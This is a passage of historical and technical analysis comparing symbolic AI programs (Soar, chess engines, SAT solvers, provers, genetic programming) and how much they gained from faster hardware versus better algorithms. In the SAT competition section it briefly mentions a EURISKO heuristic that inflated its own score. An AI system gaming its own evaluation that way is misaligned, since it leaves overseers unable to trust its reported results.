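Rules that each take little computation to match can still slow a program down when there are many of them. In *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Doorenbos (1995) objected that filtering avoids the slowdown only by preventing a program from acquiring much knowledge. He took seven programs that various people had written in Soar, generated thousands of random problems for most of them, and let each learn more than 100,000 rules. One of them, which routed messages through an imaginary organisation of 61 people, learned 113,938 rules from 6,550 problems. According to his 1993 paper, *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, no AI system had ever learned so many.

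Soar already used Rete, one of the best matching algorithms of the time. Rete stores the conditions of all the rules in a network, along with partial matches, so when a fact changes it updates only the parts that test that fact. Rules that begin with the same conditions share part of the network. In all seven programs, the computation needed for matching still rose roughly in proportion to the number of rules.

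Doorenbos found that most of the matching work was useless. In a simplified version of one program, a million rules each test six features of an object, and each feature has ten possible values. When a fact arrives about the sixth feature, Rete activates the 100,000 points in the network that test for that value. At most one of them can produce a match, because the object's first five features rule out all the others. At least 99,999 of the checks are therefore wasted, though each takes only a few instructions.

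His remedy, right unlinking, disconnects a test from the incoming facts while the rule's earlier conditions have no match, and reconnects it when they get one. A disconnected test takes no computation. Left unlinking stops partial matches from reaching a test when no fact in working memory could satisfy it. The two can conflict, since a test disconnected on both sides would never be reconnected. In *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (1994), Doorenbos combined them in a way that provably minimizes the conflict. When both sides are empty, the test stays connected to whichever side became empty first.

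With 100,000 rules in each program, the average number of wasted activations per change to working memory fell from about 6,300 to 0.5, and matching became between 44 and 225 times faster. More importantly, six of the seven programs no longer slowed steadily as they gained rules. Doorenbos let one of them continue past a million rules and saw no significant slowdown.

He then had each program solve a set of test problems before and after training, once with ordinary Rete and once with the new version, Rete/UL. The times below are in seconds.

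| Program | Rete, before and after learning | Rete/UL, before and after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler (circuit boards) | 805 → 1,641 | 756 → 175 |
| Dispatcher (routing messages) | 2,330 → 3,253 | 1,950 → 574 |
| Merle (scheduling a windscreen factory) | 1,256 → 13,278 | 959 → 624 |
| Sched (scheduling a workshop) | 343 → 5,531 | 276 → 214 |
| Radar (classifying aircraft) | 41 → 1,614 | 32 → 153 |
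| SCA-Fixed (learning categories) | 55 → 2,678 | 55 → 67 |
| SCA-Random (learning categories) | 57 → 2,254 | 55 → 113 |

With Rete, learning slowed all seven programs down, five of them by a factor of more than ten. With Rete/UL, it sped up the first four, which learned in order to save time. The other three learned in order to classify more accurately, so some slowdown was acceptable. Assembler's result is the least surprising, since its test problems came from its training set. However, its author had designed it for assembling the same board many times.

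Even with this fix, SCA-Random slowed down in proportion to the number of its rules, because different rules tested different features and many partial matches succeeded. Doorenbos also conjectured that no algorithm can guarantee fast matching for a rule language expressive enough to be useful. His results come from seven existing programs, which people had written without considering how matching would work with large numbers of rules.

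### What a faster machine would have changed

Merle shows why faster hardware could not replace the new algorithm. On a machine a thousand times faster, ordinary Rete would have taken 1.3 seconds before learning and 13.3 seconds after it. Users would have complained less, but Merle would still have run faster without its learned rules. Faster hardware does let a program hold more rules. When the time per step rises in proportion to the number of rules, a machine ten times faster can hold roughly ten times as many before each step takes as long as it used to. Parallel hardware could do better, and Doorenbos granted that a machine with one processor per rule would avoid the slowdown until the processors ran out.

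Doorenbos addressed the slowdown by replacing only Soar's matcher. He left the rule language, chunking and control loop unchanged, even though the slowdown had looked like a limit of any program that keeps adding rules. This counts against the design-error explanation, at least for speed. Expensive chunks did require a change to the rule language, but a modest one.

Better machines still mattered because, as Moravec had described, they let researchers see the problem. Earlier work on small systems had found that sharing conditions between rules hardly helped, so Tambe and colleagues left it out of their analysis. With 100,000 rules, sharing was essential, and the wasted activations that accounted for most of the computation were obvious. Even at 100 bytes each, that many rules would have filled 10 megabytes, about twenty times the space AM had for all its knowledge and working data, so nobody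 could have run the experiment in 1976.

### Why Soar did not take off

After 1995 a program in Soar could learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much. Cyc's staff had needed about ten person-years to enter 100,000 statements, whereas the Soar program Merle learned 105,699 rules from 160 scheduling problems. If the number of rules had been holding symbolic programs back, they should have started to improve without limit at this point.

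But most chunks only shorten derivations that the program could already make. In the example above, Soar could already derive J from C, D, E and F, and the chunk lets it skip the derivation. Chunks can also contribute to later subgoals and so to later chunks. This gives Soar a kind of closure, which Haase had found missing from CANONIZE, but the new rules are still consequences of the old ones. Zito-Wolf likewise argued that PRODIGY and the whole family of methods, including chunking, restate existing knowledge and cannot take in anything that it does not imply. The restatement is useful because speed can bring harder problems within reach, but it does not give a program new concepts.

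Soar could store new information when something outside supplied it. Dispatcher memorised answers from a database, Radar received the correct classification after each example, and Sched asked a human supervisor which job to schedule next and guessed at the reasons for the advice. Even then, the programmers had fixed the vocabulary. SCA-Fixed learned 154,251 rules without inventing a new feature. Every rule drew on the same twelve features, each with twelve possible values, to assign objects to one of twelve classes. AM and EURISKO did invent new terms, though AM's hit rate fell as it ran.

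Soar also could not change its own method of learning. It could add rules, including rules about which action to prefer, but it could not read, edit or delete them, and both chunking and its decision procedure were fixed code. Soar therefore avoided the bugs that EURISKO introduced whenever it edited its control loop, but it was not a fully reflective architecture.

None of Doorenbos's seven programs was built to look for new concepts, so their record does not prove that a discovery program built on Soar would have failed. Its designers would have had to add a way to propose new terms and a test for deciding which to keep, because a faster matcher does not provide them.

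## Symbolic search methods that improved greatly with more computation

Soar's learned rules made it faster but gave it no new concepts, whereas other symbolic programs kept getting better results as computers improved. Chess programs, logic solvers and theorem provers all use explicit rules to search through explicit moves or statements, and some now do things no person can. Since symbolic programs in general did not stall, AM and EURISKO must have stalled because they lacked something these other programs had.

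### Chess

A classic chess program looks ahead to a certain depth, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, tested how much depth was worth by making Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that looked one ply further ahead. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, gives the average gains as 246 rating points per ply in the experiment published in 1982 and 217 in a larger one the next year. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a player who is $d$ points stronger should score

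$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points, so 217 points means a score of about 78%.

If each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes two and a half doublings of speed, so each doubling was worth 90 to 100 points. In a 2005 oral history, Thompson recalled roughly calculating in the early 1980s that a program could compete for the world title at 12 or 13 plies. Belle reached about 8 plies. By 1980 it was examining 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

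IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine used 480 special-purpose chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that match, nearly 800 times Belle's speed. If each extra ply requires 5.5 times the speed, Deep Blue should have searched about 3.9 plies deeper than Belle's 8, or about 11.9. Its designers estimated that a three-minute search reached 12.2. The close agreement is partly luck, since Deep Blue gave up about two plies of uniform depth to follow forcing moves further. Still, Thompson's forecast from the compute trend was about right.

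An earlier version of Deep Blue, with 216 chips, lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. Afterwards the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. They increased its features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to fix weaknesses that Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the rematch which change mattered more.

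Heinz also doubted the early experiments, because 20 games are too few to measure a rating difference reliably. He ran 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6 searching 5 to 12 plies deep. As both copies searched deeper, the one with the greater depth won less often and drew more. Extra search therefore brought smaller gains at greater depths, though thousands of games were needed to show this.

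Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, now searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to its version 18 release notes. Until 2020 it scored positions with a function that experts had written from chess concepts and then tuned. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the replacement, a small neural network trained on millions of positions and the scores that moderate-depth searches had given them. The same search used both kinds of evaluation. Stockfish reported that version 12, the first release with the network, typically beat version 11 in at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

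The developers kept the hand-written function unchanged, hoping that its ideas would improve the network or the search, but they never did. Five releases later the function made up about a quarter of the program's code, and Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* puts its remaining value at roughly 2 rating points. The developers deleted it in Stockfish 16.1. For version 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions.

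The hand-written chess knowledge reached a limit, much as Sutton would expect, but the symbolic search around it is still in use. The developers could measure a difference as small as 2 points because they could run three tests of 100,000 games each.

### How a SAT solver learns from a dead end

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its parts to be true. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, give a small example with four variables and eight clauses:

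$$\begin{aligned}
&(1)\;\; a \lor b \lor \neg c &\qquad &(2)\;\; \neg a \lor \neg b \lor c\\
&(3)\;\; b \lor c \lor \neg d &\qquad &(4)\;\; \neg b \lor \neg c \lor d\\
&(5)\;\; a \lor c \lor d &\qquad &(6)\;\; \neg a \lor \neg c \lor \neg d\\
&(7)\;\; \neg a \lor b \lor d &\qquad &(8)\;\; a \lor \neg b \lor \neg d
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a solver guesses that $a$ and $b$ are both true. Clause 2 then forces $c$ to be true, and clause 4 forces $d$ to be true. But clause 6 does not allow $a$, $c$ and $d$ to all be true, so the solver has hit a conflict.

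An older solver would simply undo its last guess. Conflict-driven clause learning, the method in most modern solvers, first works out what caused the conflict. The values of $a$, $c$ and $d$ broke clause 6. But $d$ followed from $b$ and $c$, and $c$ followed from $a$ and $b$, so $a$ and $b$ were enough to cause the trouble by themselves. The solver adds the new clause $\neg a \lor \neg b$, which rules out four of the 16 possible assignments at once. It then carries on:

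| Values assumed or already learned | Values forced | Clause broken | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ true (guesses) | $c$ true, $d$ true | 6 | $\neg a \lor \neg b$ |
| $a$ true (guess) | $b$ false, $d$ true, $c$ true | 6 | $\neg a$ |
| $a$ false (learned), $b$ true (guess) | $d$ false, $c$ true | 4 | $\neg b$ |
| $a$ and $b$ false (learned) | $c$ false, $d$ true | 3 | none, because no guess is left to blame |

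The last conflict involves no guesses, so the formula has no solution.

Clause learning is a limited form of self-improvement, since the solver gets better at a problem while working on it, and it closely resembles chunking in Soar. SAT solvers had a utility problem too, because a long run can produce millions of clauses. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) describes some of the remedies. The solver Glucose used a better measure of which learned clauses to keep, much as PRODIGY discarded rules of low utility. Chaff introduced "watched literals", which let a solver ignore a clause as long as two of its parts could still be true. Doorenbos's unlinking had saved work in a similar way. People devised these remedies, and newer solvers beat older ones even on the same hardware.

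### A proof of 200 terabytes

Heule and colleagues used these methods to determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. The team proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

They gave each number a variable (true for red, false for blue) and each triple two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. This produced 18,944 clauses for the numbers up to 7,825. They then dropped any triple containing a number that appeared in no other triple, because they could colour that number last, using whichever colour the triple needed. Repeating this step left 3,745 variables, which allow about $10^{1127}$ colourings.

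The team next split the problem into a million parts, and each part into many smaller pieces. A clause-learning solver worked through the pieces, reusing what it had learned from one piece on the next in the same part. The whole computation took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. The team had first estimated 300,000 hours, then reduced the time by manually adjusting the formula used to choose where to split.

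On a PDP-10 a thousand times slower than one of those cores, the same work would have taken 4,000 years, if the machine had had enough memory. Too little computation was the obstacle here, but the design was also essential, since no computer could have tried $10^{1127}$ colourings one at a time.

The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took another 16,000 hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check by a formally verified program. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor days, and the verified check took 2,608. The check is exact, but confirming that no colouring exists may take longer than finding the proof, whereas a computer can confirm a valid colouring in a second.

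People can also follow a partial explanation of the answer. Every valid colouring up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot take either colour.

Exact checks also catch faulty solvers. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) report in *SAT Competition 2020* that the main track required a solution or a proof for every answer. The organisers disqualified six of the 64 entries for claiming solutions that did not work and removed four from the main track for invalid proofs. A separate program checks a SAT solver's answers, so the solver cannot gain by inflating its own score, as one EURISKO heuristic did.

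### Theorem provers

A theorem prover searches for a chain of logical steps from a set of axioms to a conclusion. In 1996 William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory used one called EQP to settle the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. The conjecture said that a few simple equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of terms joined by $+$ do not matter. The other, with $n$ standing for "not", is

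$$n\big(n(x+y) + n(x+n(y))\big) = x$$

EQP's successful search ran for about eight days and used about 30 megabytes of memory, about 60 times what AM had for its knowledge and working data. EQP proved a new mathematical result, but a person had chosen the statement to prove.

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in 2024, applied provers to millions of questions. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe how participants took 4,694 simple laws about an operation that combines two things into one, such as $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$, and asked for each pair whether the first law implies the second. In one simple case, the law $x = y \diamond z$ implies every other law, because its right side does not mention $x$ and so everything must equal the same thing.

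The project answered all 22,028,942 questions of this kind by April 2025, with proofs that a computer could check. About 37% of the implications were true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, thanks to shortcuts such as chaining one implication to another.

McCune's later prover, Prover9, can prove all the consequences of almost any of the 4,694 laws in a second or less with its default settings. At a second each, all of them would take about 80 minutes. Prover9 limits its search by discarding formulas above a certain weight, which depends mainly on length. AM had no such limit on its growing definitions. A prover can use such a limit because it only needs to reach a given conclusion, and for these laws short formulas were nearly always enough.

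The false implications were harder. Refuting one means finding an operation that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Small multiplication tables refuted many, but a couple of dozen needed special constructions, and one took several months. When the participants considered only operations on finite sets, one implication and its mirror image remained open.

*Employing the newest AI tools* (Brox, 2025) quotes Tao as saying that the older provers were "far cheaper to run" and already handled the great majority of the implications that advanced AI tools could. Tao noted that participants had done most of the work in 2024, before the most advanced models of the time became available, and he could imagine such tools playing a larger part in similar projects. His comparison is about cost on a particular set of questions and does not mean that provers are better at mathematics in general.

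Bolan and colleagues trained a small neural network for the narrower task of predicting the answers. After training on 1% of the pairs and tuning on another 1%, it predicted the rest with 99.3% accuracy. The participants thought that such a network could be used to choose which questions provers try first. It could not replace the provers, since even the best version, at 99.7% accuracy, would get about 66,000 of the 22 million pairs wrong.

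The time needed to find a proof can rise quickly as laws get longer. The 4,694 laws in the main project use the operation at most four times. A side project looked for laws with up to eight uses that fully define division in a group, a basic structure in algebra. Some of its single proofs took 20 times as long as checking all 8,178,279 true implications in the main project. One took several hours to find, though Prover9 later needed only 0.2 seconds with well-chosen settings. The participants could neither prove nor refute 13 other candidate laws, despite attempts lasting up to ten hours. More time usually helps a prover, but nobody can predict how much it will need.

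### Programs that search for programs

Chess engines search for moves and provers search for proofs, whereas AM and EURISKO edited code. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, showed that faster machines could also help in searching for code. His method, genetic programming, starts with a large population of random programs. It tests each program, favours those that score well, and makes new programs by swapping randomly chosen pieces between them. Then it repeats the process.

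Like Lenat, Koza initially wrote his programs in Lisp. But he chose building blocks that could each accept the output of any other, so a random swap always produced a program that would run. For circuit design, the edits could be random because a simulator gave a good measure of how closely each candidate's behaviour matched what Koza wanted.

In *Genetic Programming IV* (2003), Koza and his co-authors compared their results over five generations of hardware.

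| Hardware | Years | Relative computing power | New kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | Two results as good as human work, unrelated to patents |
| 64-processor Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | Reinvention of patented 20th-century designs |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | Circuits including their physical layout |
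| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | Reinvention of patented 21st-century designs |
| The same machine, with four-week runs | 2002 | 130,000 | Two new inventions that could be patented |

Koza's results are the closest we have to a record of what a program like EURISKO might have done with more computing power. He started on a similar Lisp machine, and his results became more impressive with each increase in computing power. However, the table does not isolate the effect of hardware, because Koza judged the importance of his own results, chose harder problems as his machines improved, and added new techniques. Genetic programming later remained a specialist tool for jobs such as circuit design and fitting equations to data, while most of the growth in computing went to neural networks.

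AutoML-Zero, a 2020 project by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, came closer to Lenat's goal because it searched for learning algorithms. Each candidate program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the result. All three started empty. The search added, removed or changed single instructions, drawn from about 65 basic mathematical operations, and kept the candidates that learned best on small image-recognition tasks.

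It rediscovered linear models, then small neural networks that learned by gradient descent (adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error). It later found refinements that researchers already used, such as averaging a model's weights over time.

Good algorithms were very rare in this space. Real and colleagues put the rate as low as one in $10^{12}$ for some tasks, a thousand times rarer than the one-in-a-billion rate that Lenat had thought unsuitable for automation in the 1980s. At half an hour per mathematical concept, EURISKO would have needed about 57 million years to test that many candidates. A modern processor core could test up to about 10,000 small algorithms a second, so 1,000 cores could test $10^{12}$ in a little over a day. Evolution needed fewer tests than blind search because it could build on partial successes.

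AutoML-Zero is evidence that a program can find useful learning methods by editing code. But it never used those methods to improve its own search, which its designers kept fixed. In 2023 another Google team used program search to find Lion, a method for training neural networks. The search started from a good existing method instead of an empty program, and people simplified the result.

### A fixed goal, an exact check and a use for extra time

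All these programs had a goal that people had set in advance, such as winning the game or proving the equation, and a mechanical test of success that the programs could not alter. Their search procedures could also use extra time to look deeper or try more candidates. Lenat's programs had only some of these features.

| Program | Goal | Test of success | What it did with more time | What it could change in itself |
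|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Win the game | Result under the rules | Searched deeper | Nothing during a game beyond stored results |
| SAT solvers | Solve or refute a formula | Checkable solution or proof | Covered more cases | Its stock of learned clauses |
| Theorem provers | Prove a given statement | Checkable steps | Derived more consequences | Its stock of derived statements |
| Genetic programming and AutoML-Zero | Score well on a task | Simulation or test data | Tried more programs | The candidates, but not the search |
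| EURISKO, fleet design | Win battles | Simulated battle | Tried more fleets, with daily weeding by Lenat | Its heuristics and, in principle, its control code |
| EURISKO, mathematics | Find interesting concepts | Its own rules and Lenat's judgment | Tried more concepts, with diminishing guidance | The same |
| AM | Find interesting concepts | Lenat's rules | Built longer definitions | Its concepts, but not its heuristics |

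EURISKO's fleet work, its greatest success, had nearly all of these traits, while its mathematics lacked both a definite goal and an outside test.

These traits come from a list of successes, so they may be necessary but not sufficient. The 13 unresolved laws had a fixed goal and an exact check, yet hours of computing did not settle them. The successful programs also did not improve through computation alone. People adjusted where the Pythagorean proof split its cases and rewrote Deep Blue's evaluation function.

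This record still gives considerable support to the compute-scarcity explanation. It refutes the claim that all symbolic programs would have stalled however fast the machine, and it supports the claim that symbolic methods would keep improving if people were free to rewrite them. Koza's results suggest that blind edits to programs can become productive on a fast computer even if they look hopeless on a slow one. EURISKO might well have gained a lot from better hardware if it had worked only on problems like the fleet game.

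The same record suggests more precisely what the design error may have been, because almost all the successful programs lacked a reflective architecture. Their developers improved the search procedures by changing them and measuring the results, which was the work Lenat wanted to automate. This does not prove that reflection could never have worked, since most of these developers had no reason to try it, but EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its control loop had failed.

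Clause learning is the main exception, though a very restricted one. A learned clause follows logically from the original formula, so a bad one can waste time but cannot make the answer wrong. EURISKO's edits were not guaranteed to keep its results correct.

In the Equational Theories Project, people still decided what deserved attention, which had been AM's main job. While working through the implications, participants noticed an unfamiliar family of structures, which they named weak central groupoids. Every finite example they found had either $n^2$ or $2n^2$ elements for some whole number $n$, but they have not proved that this always holds. The provers had helped settle which laws such structures obey, but nobody had given them a test for whether the structures were interesting.

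## Experiments that pair old programs with new machines

People rewrote chess engines and logic solvers while computers were getting faster, so the record of improvement doesn't show how much came from better code and how much from faster hardware. Researchers can partly separate the two with a swap experiment, which runs an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old one. The most careful swap experiments are on chess engines and solvers, but they are relevant to what a faster computer would have done for AM and EURISKO.

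### SAT solvers twenty years apart

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared two imaginary teams. One team had modern SAT solvers and a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. The other had solvers from 1996 to 2003 and a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved on each machine.

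| Solver | On the 1999 machine | On the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver solved 106 problems on the old machine, compared with 93 for the best old solver on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

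Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more formulas, while siege solved two and a half times as many as before. An old program can therefore gain a lot or very little from a new machine. The three modern solvers also ranked in the opposite order on the two machines, with Glucose best on the old one and worst on the new one. Presumably the developers of the newest solvers tuned them for the computers they had.

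In the best result for each pairing, new hardware alone added 20 formulas to the original 73, and new software alone added 33. Both together added 122, which is 69 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 69 are an interaction effect, which appears only when better design and more computation are combined.

The choice of formulas affects these results. Glucose solved almost every formula in a collection from the early 1990s in under a second, and many recent formulas were too big for the 1999 machine, so the researchers chose formulas from competitions in 2009 and 2012. They warn that other formulas or solvers could give a different result.

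In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran competition-winning solvers from three decades on identical computers, so only the software differed. On 300 problems from the 2011 competition, Chaff (2001) solved 103 and a 2021 version of Kissat solved 245. On 400 problems from 2022, Chaff solved 47 and Kissat solved 284. The old solvers did worst on the newest problems, which people chose when much better solvers were available.

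Getting the old solvers to run took 9,758 lines of patches. Several had fixed limits on the length of a line or a clause, and some silently cut off anything longer. An old program can therefore fail on a new machine because of a limit its author set for a small one. This could easily happen with AM, which Lenat wrote to fit into half a megabyte.

### Splitting the speed-up in integer programming

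An integer program is a problem of finding the best plan that satisfies a list of constraints, where some quantities, such as the number of aircraft to send, must be whole numbers. A solver divides the problem into cases and discards those that cannot beat the best plan found so far. Like a SAT solver, it has a fixed goal and an exact test of success.

Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading commercial solvers, has published some of the best-known figures on solver speed-ups. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, covers both integer programs and linear programs, the easier kind, with no whole-number requirement. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplied estimates for software and hardware to get a total speed-up of 450 billion times. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from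 2001 to 2020*, found far smaller speed-ups by timing old programs on a still-working Pentium III.

| Problems and source | Period | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| Integer, Bixby | 1991–2007 | not given | 29,000 |
| Integer, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 1991–2015 | 570,000 (from 1993) | 780,000 |
| Linear, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 |
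| Integer, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 |

Bixby got the figure of 29,000 by running twelve versions of one solver, CPLEX, on 1,892 real problems, measuring how much faster each version was than the one before, and multiplying the results. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speed-up of 68. Much of the gap comes from problems that the first version didn't finish within the time limit. Lodi's study stopped each attempt at 30,000 seconds, by which point the first version had solved 15% of the problems and the last had solved 67%. If the first version would have needed a century to solve a problem, counting it as 30,000 seconds leaves out nearly all of the improvement on that problem.

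Koch and colleagues reported unsolved problems separately. On integer problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times faster on the same computer. In a standard 2017 collection of 240 problems, 149 remained unsolved after each old solver had run for a full day on a modern machine. The new solvers typically solved these in 104 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the new solvers, because their developers had tuned them on problems from such collections.

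Given 24 hours per problem instead of two, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems. According to Koch and colleagues, a problem almost always goes from unsolvable to solvable because of a better algorithm, and faster hardware contributes more once solvers can already handle the problem. On a faster machine, the old solvers finished familiar problems sooner but solved few new ones, which is the closest measured parallel to EURISKO's stall.

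The compute-scarcity explanation relies on Moravec's trend, which implies a 10,000-fold gain over two decades, but the same solver on one processor core ran only about 20 times faster. Much of the later progress in hardware came from extra cores, larger memories and new instructions, which an old program like EURISKO could not have used unless someone rewrote it.

Bixby's history gives mixed support to Moravec's view that faster machines lead researchers to better methods. Around 1970, larger IBM computers let people try ideas that had been unworkable. But for most of the next three decades, commercial solvers used much the same integer-programming methods while computers improved. Theorists kept publishing better methods, and in 1998 the developers of CPLEX finally added many of them, making the program ten times faster in a single release. Bixby thinks the older programs had been good enough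 to slow further development.

### Chess engines on the computers of the 1990s

A new program may be better than an old one on any machine, or only on the big machines its developers wrote it for. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) proposed two matches to distinguish these possibilities and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. In the first match, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old engine needs to keep up. The first match measures improvements that would have been useful at the time, while the second also counts adaptation to bigger computers.

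Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run something close to the first match. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with no neural network, could examine, and estimated its rating at each limit. He concluded that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, looked up how fast Stockfish actually ran on old processors and moved the date to 1997. That was still about nine years before ordinary chess programs reached that level on the computers of their own time.

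In Hippke's ratings, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level when it examined roughly 100,000 positions a move. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in a three-minute search, some 200,000 times as many. The ratio is rough because Deep Blue counted positions differently and because engines and people are rated on separate lists. Even so, a better program could have replaced almost all of the special hardware IBM built for the match.

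The same measurements show how much computation matters when there is very little of it. At 17 million positions a move, halving the number lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points. Below 35,000 positions, each halving lowered it by between 200 and 335. This gives some support to the compute-scarcity explanation, because a program can look hopeless on a slow machine and then improve quickly with each doubling of speed, provided it uses the extra time well.

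The other match is harder to run. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the 1990s engine Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish on a modern computer, so the results could not show how far behind it was. The experimenter then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, but hardware had improved only eightfold in between. An eightfold increase in computation closed 30–50% of the rating gap, depending on which ratings he used. All the games were short, but he expected longer ones to give similar results.

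*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which used statistics instead of matches, attributed a larger share of the improvement to computing power. It estimated that share at 49–94% in several fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction. Steady gains in those fields required exponential growth in computing power.

In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, Zhukov (2025) reported a more lopsided match, in which Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, lost badly to a 2020 version of Stockfish on the same hardware, even with 1,000 times as much thinking time. The programmer Christopher Whittington objected that the result did not come purely from better algorithms. He said Stockfish uses large tables in memory and builds up knowledge of the position in the first milliseconds of its search, and an old machine could have done neither. As a stricter test, another poster suggested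 fitting the new ideas into the 64 kilobytes of program memory that the best home chess computers had in the early 1990s.

In Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025), a player who writes as EvilNalu slowed Stockfish 17.1 to the equivalent of about 100 positions a second. The slowed engine still beat the first version of Stockfish, which examined 1.8 million positions a second, with 43 wins, 24 losses and 33 draws. EvilNalu put the slowed engine's rating near 2900 and guessed that a 1980s processor could match its speed. But a 1980s machine would not have had nearly enough memory for Stockfish's neural network.

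The network also contains the results of earlier computation, because its developers trained it on modern machines. When a new engine does well on a slow computer, it does so partly because of the fast computers used to develop it. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books and other precomputed knowledge if producing them took more computation than the old engine's makers could have used, or at least to measure their effect. For AM and EURISKO, the equivalent question is how much better Lenat's own rules would have been if he could have tested each one overnight on a thousand problems.

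### A digit reader from 1989

A useful contrast is the small neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it as closely as he could in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). The original training images are lost, so he used similar ones, and he had to guess a few details of the network.

Training the original network took three days on a 1989 workstation. Training the rebuilt version took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, about 3,000 times faster. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original, and the difference probably comes from the substitute images. So the faster machine produced about the same network sooner, and training the network for longer didn't help much.

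Karpathy then changed the method and the amount of data.

| Version | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| With newer methods | 7,291 | 32 |
| With more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| With both | 50,000 | 24 |

The newer methods included a different error measure, a better training rule, shifting the images by a pixel to create extra examples, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training so that it relied less on any one part. Together they removed 50 of the 82 mistakes. They also almost quadrupled the training time, to what would have been about 12 days on the 1989 machine. LeCun's team could have waited that long, so they missed this gain because they lacked the ideas, not because they lacked computing power.

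Researchers in 1989 would have had trouble finding those ideas, though. Karpathy could try a change and see the result within a few minutes, but each attempt would have taken them days. He also ran out of easy improvements to the small network, and thought further large gains would need a bigger one. Many later inventions only help in much larger networks, so researchers then could hardly have discovered that they were useful.

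More data alone removed 28 mistakes and better methods alone removed 50, but together they removed 58 rather than 78, so their benefits partly overlapped. For the SAT solvers, the combined gain from hardware and software was larger than the sum of their separate gains. The SAT result is therefore not a general rule about how different kinds of progress combine.

### The Logic Theorist runs again

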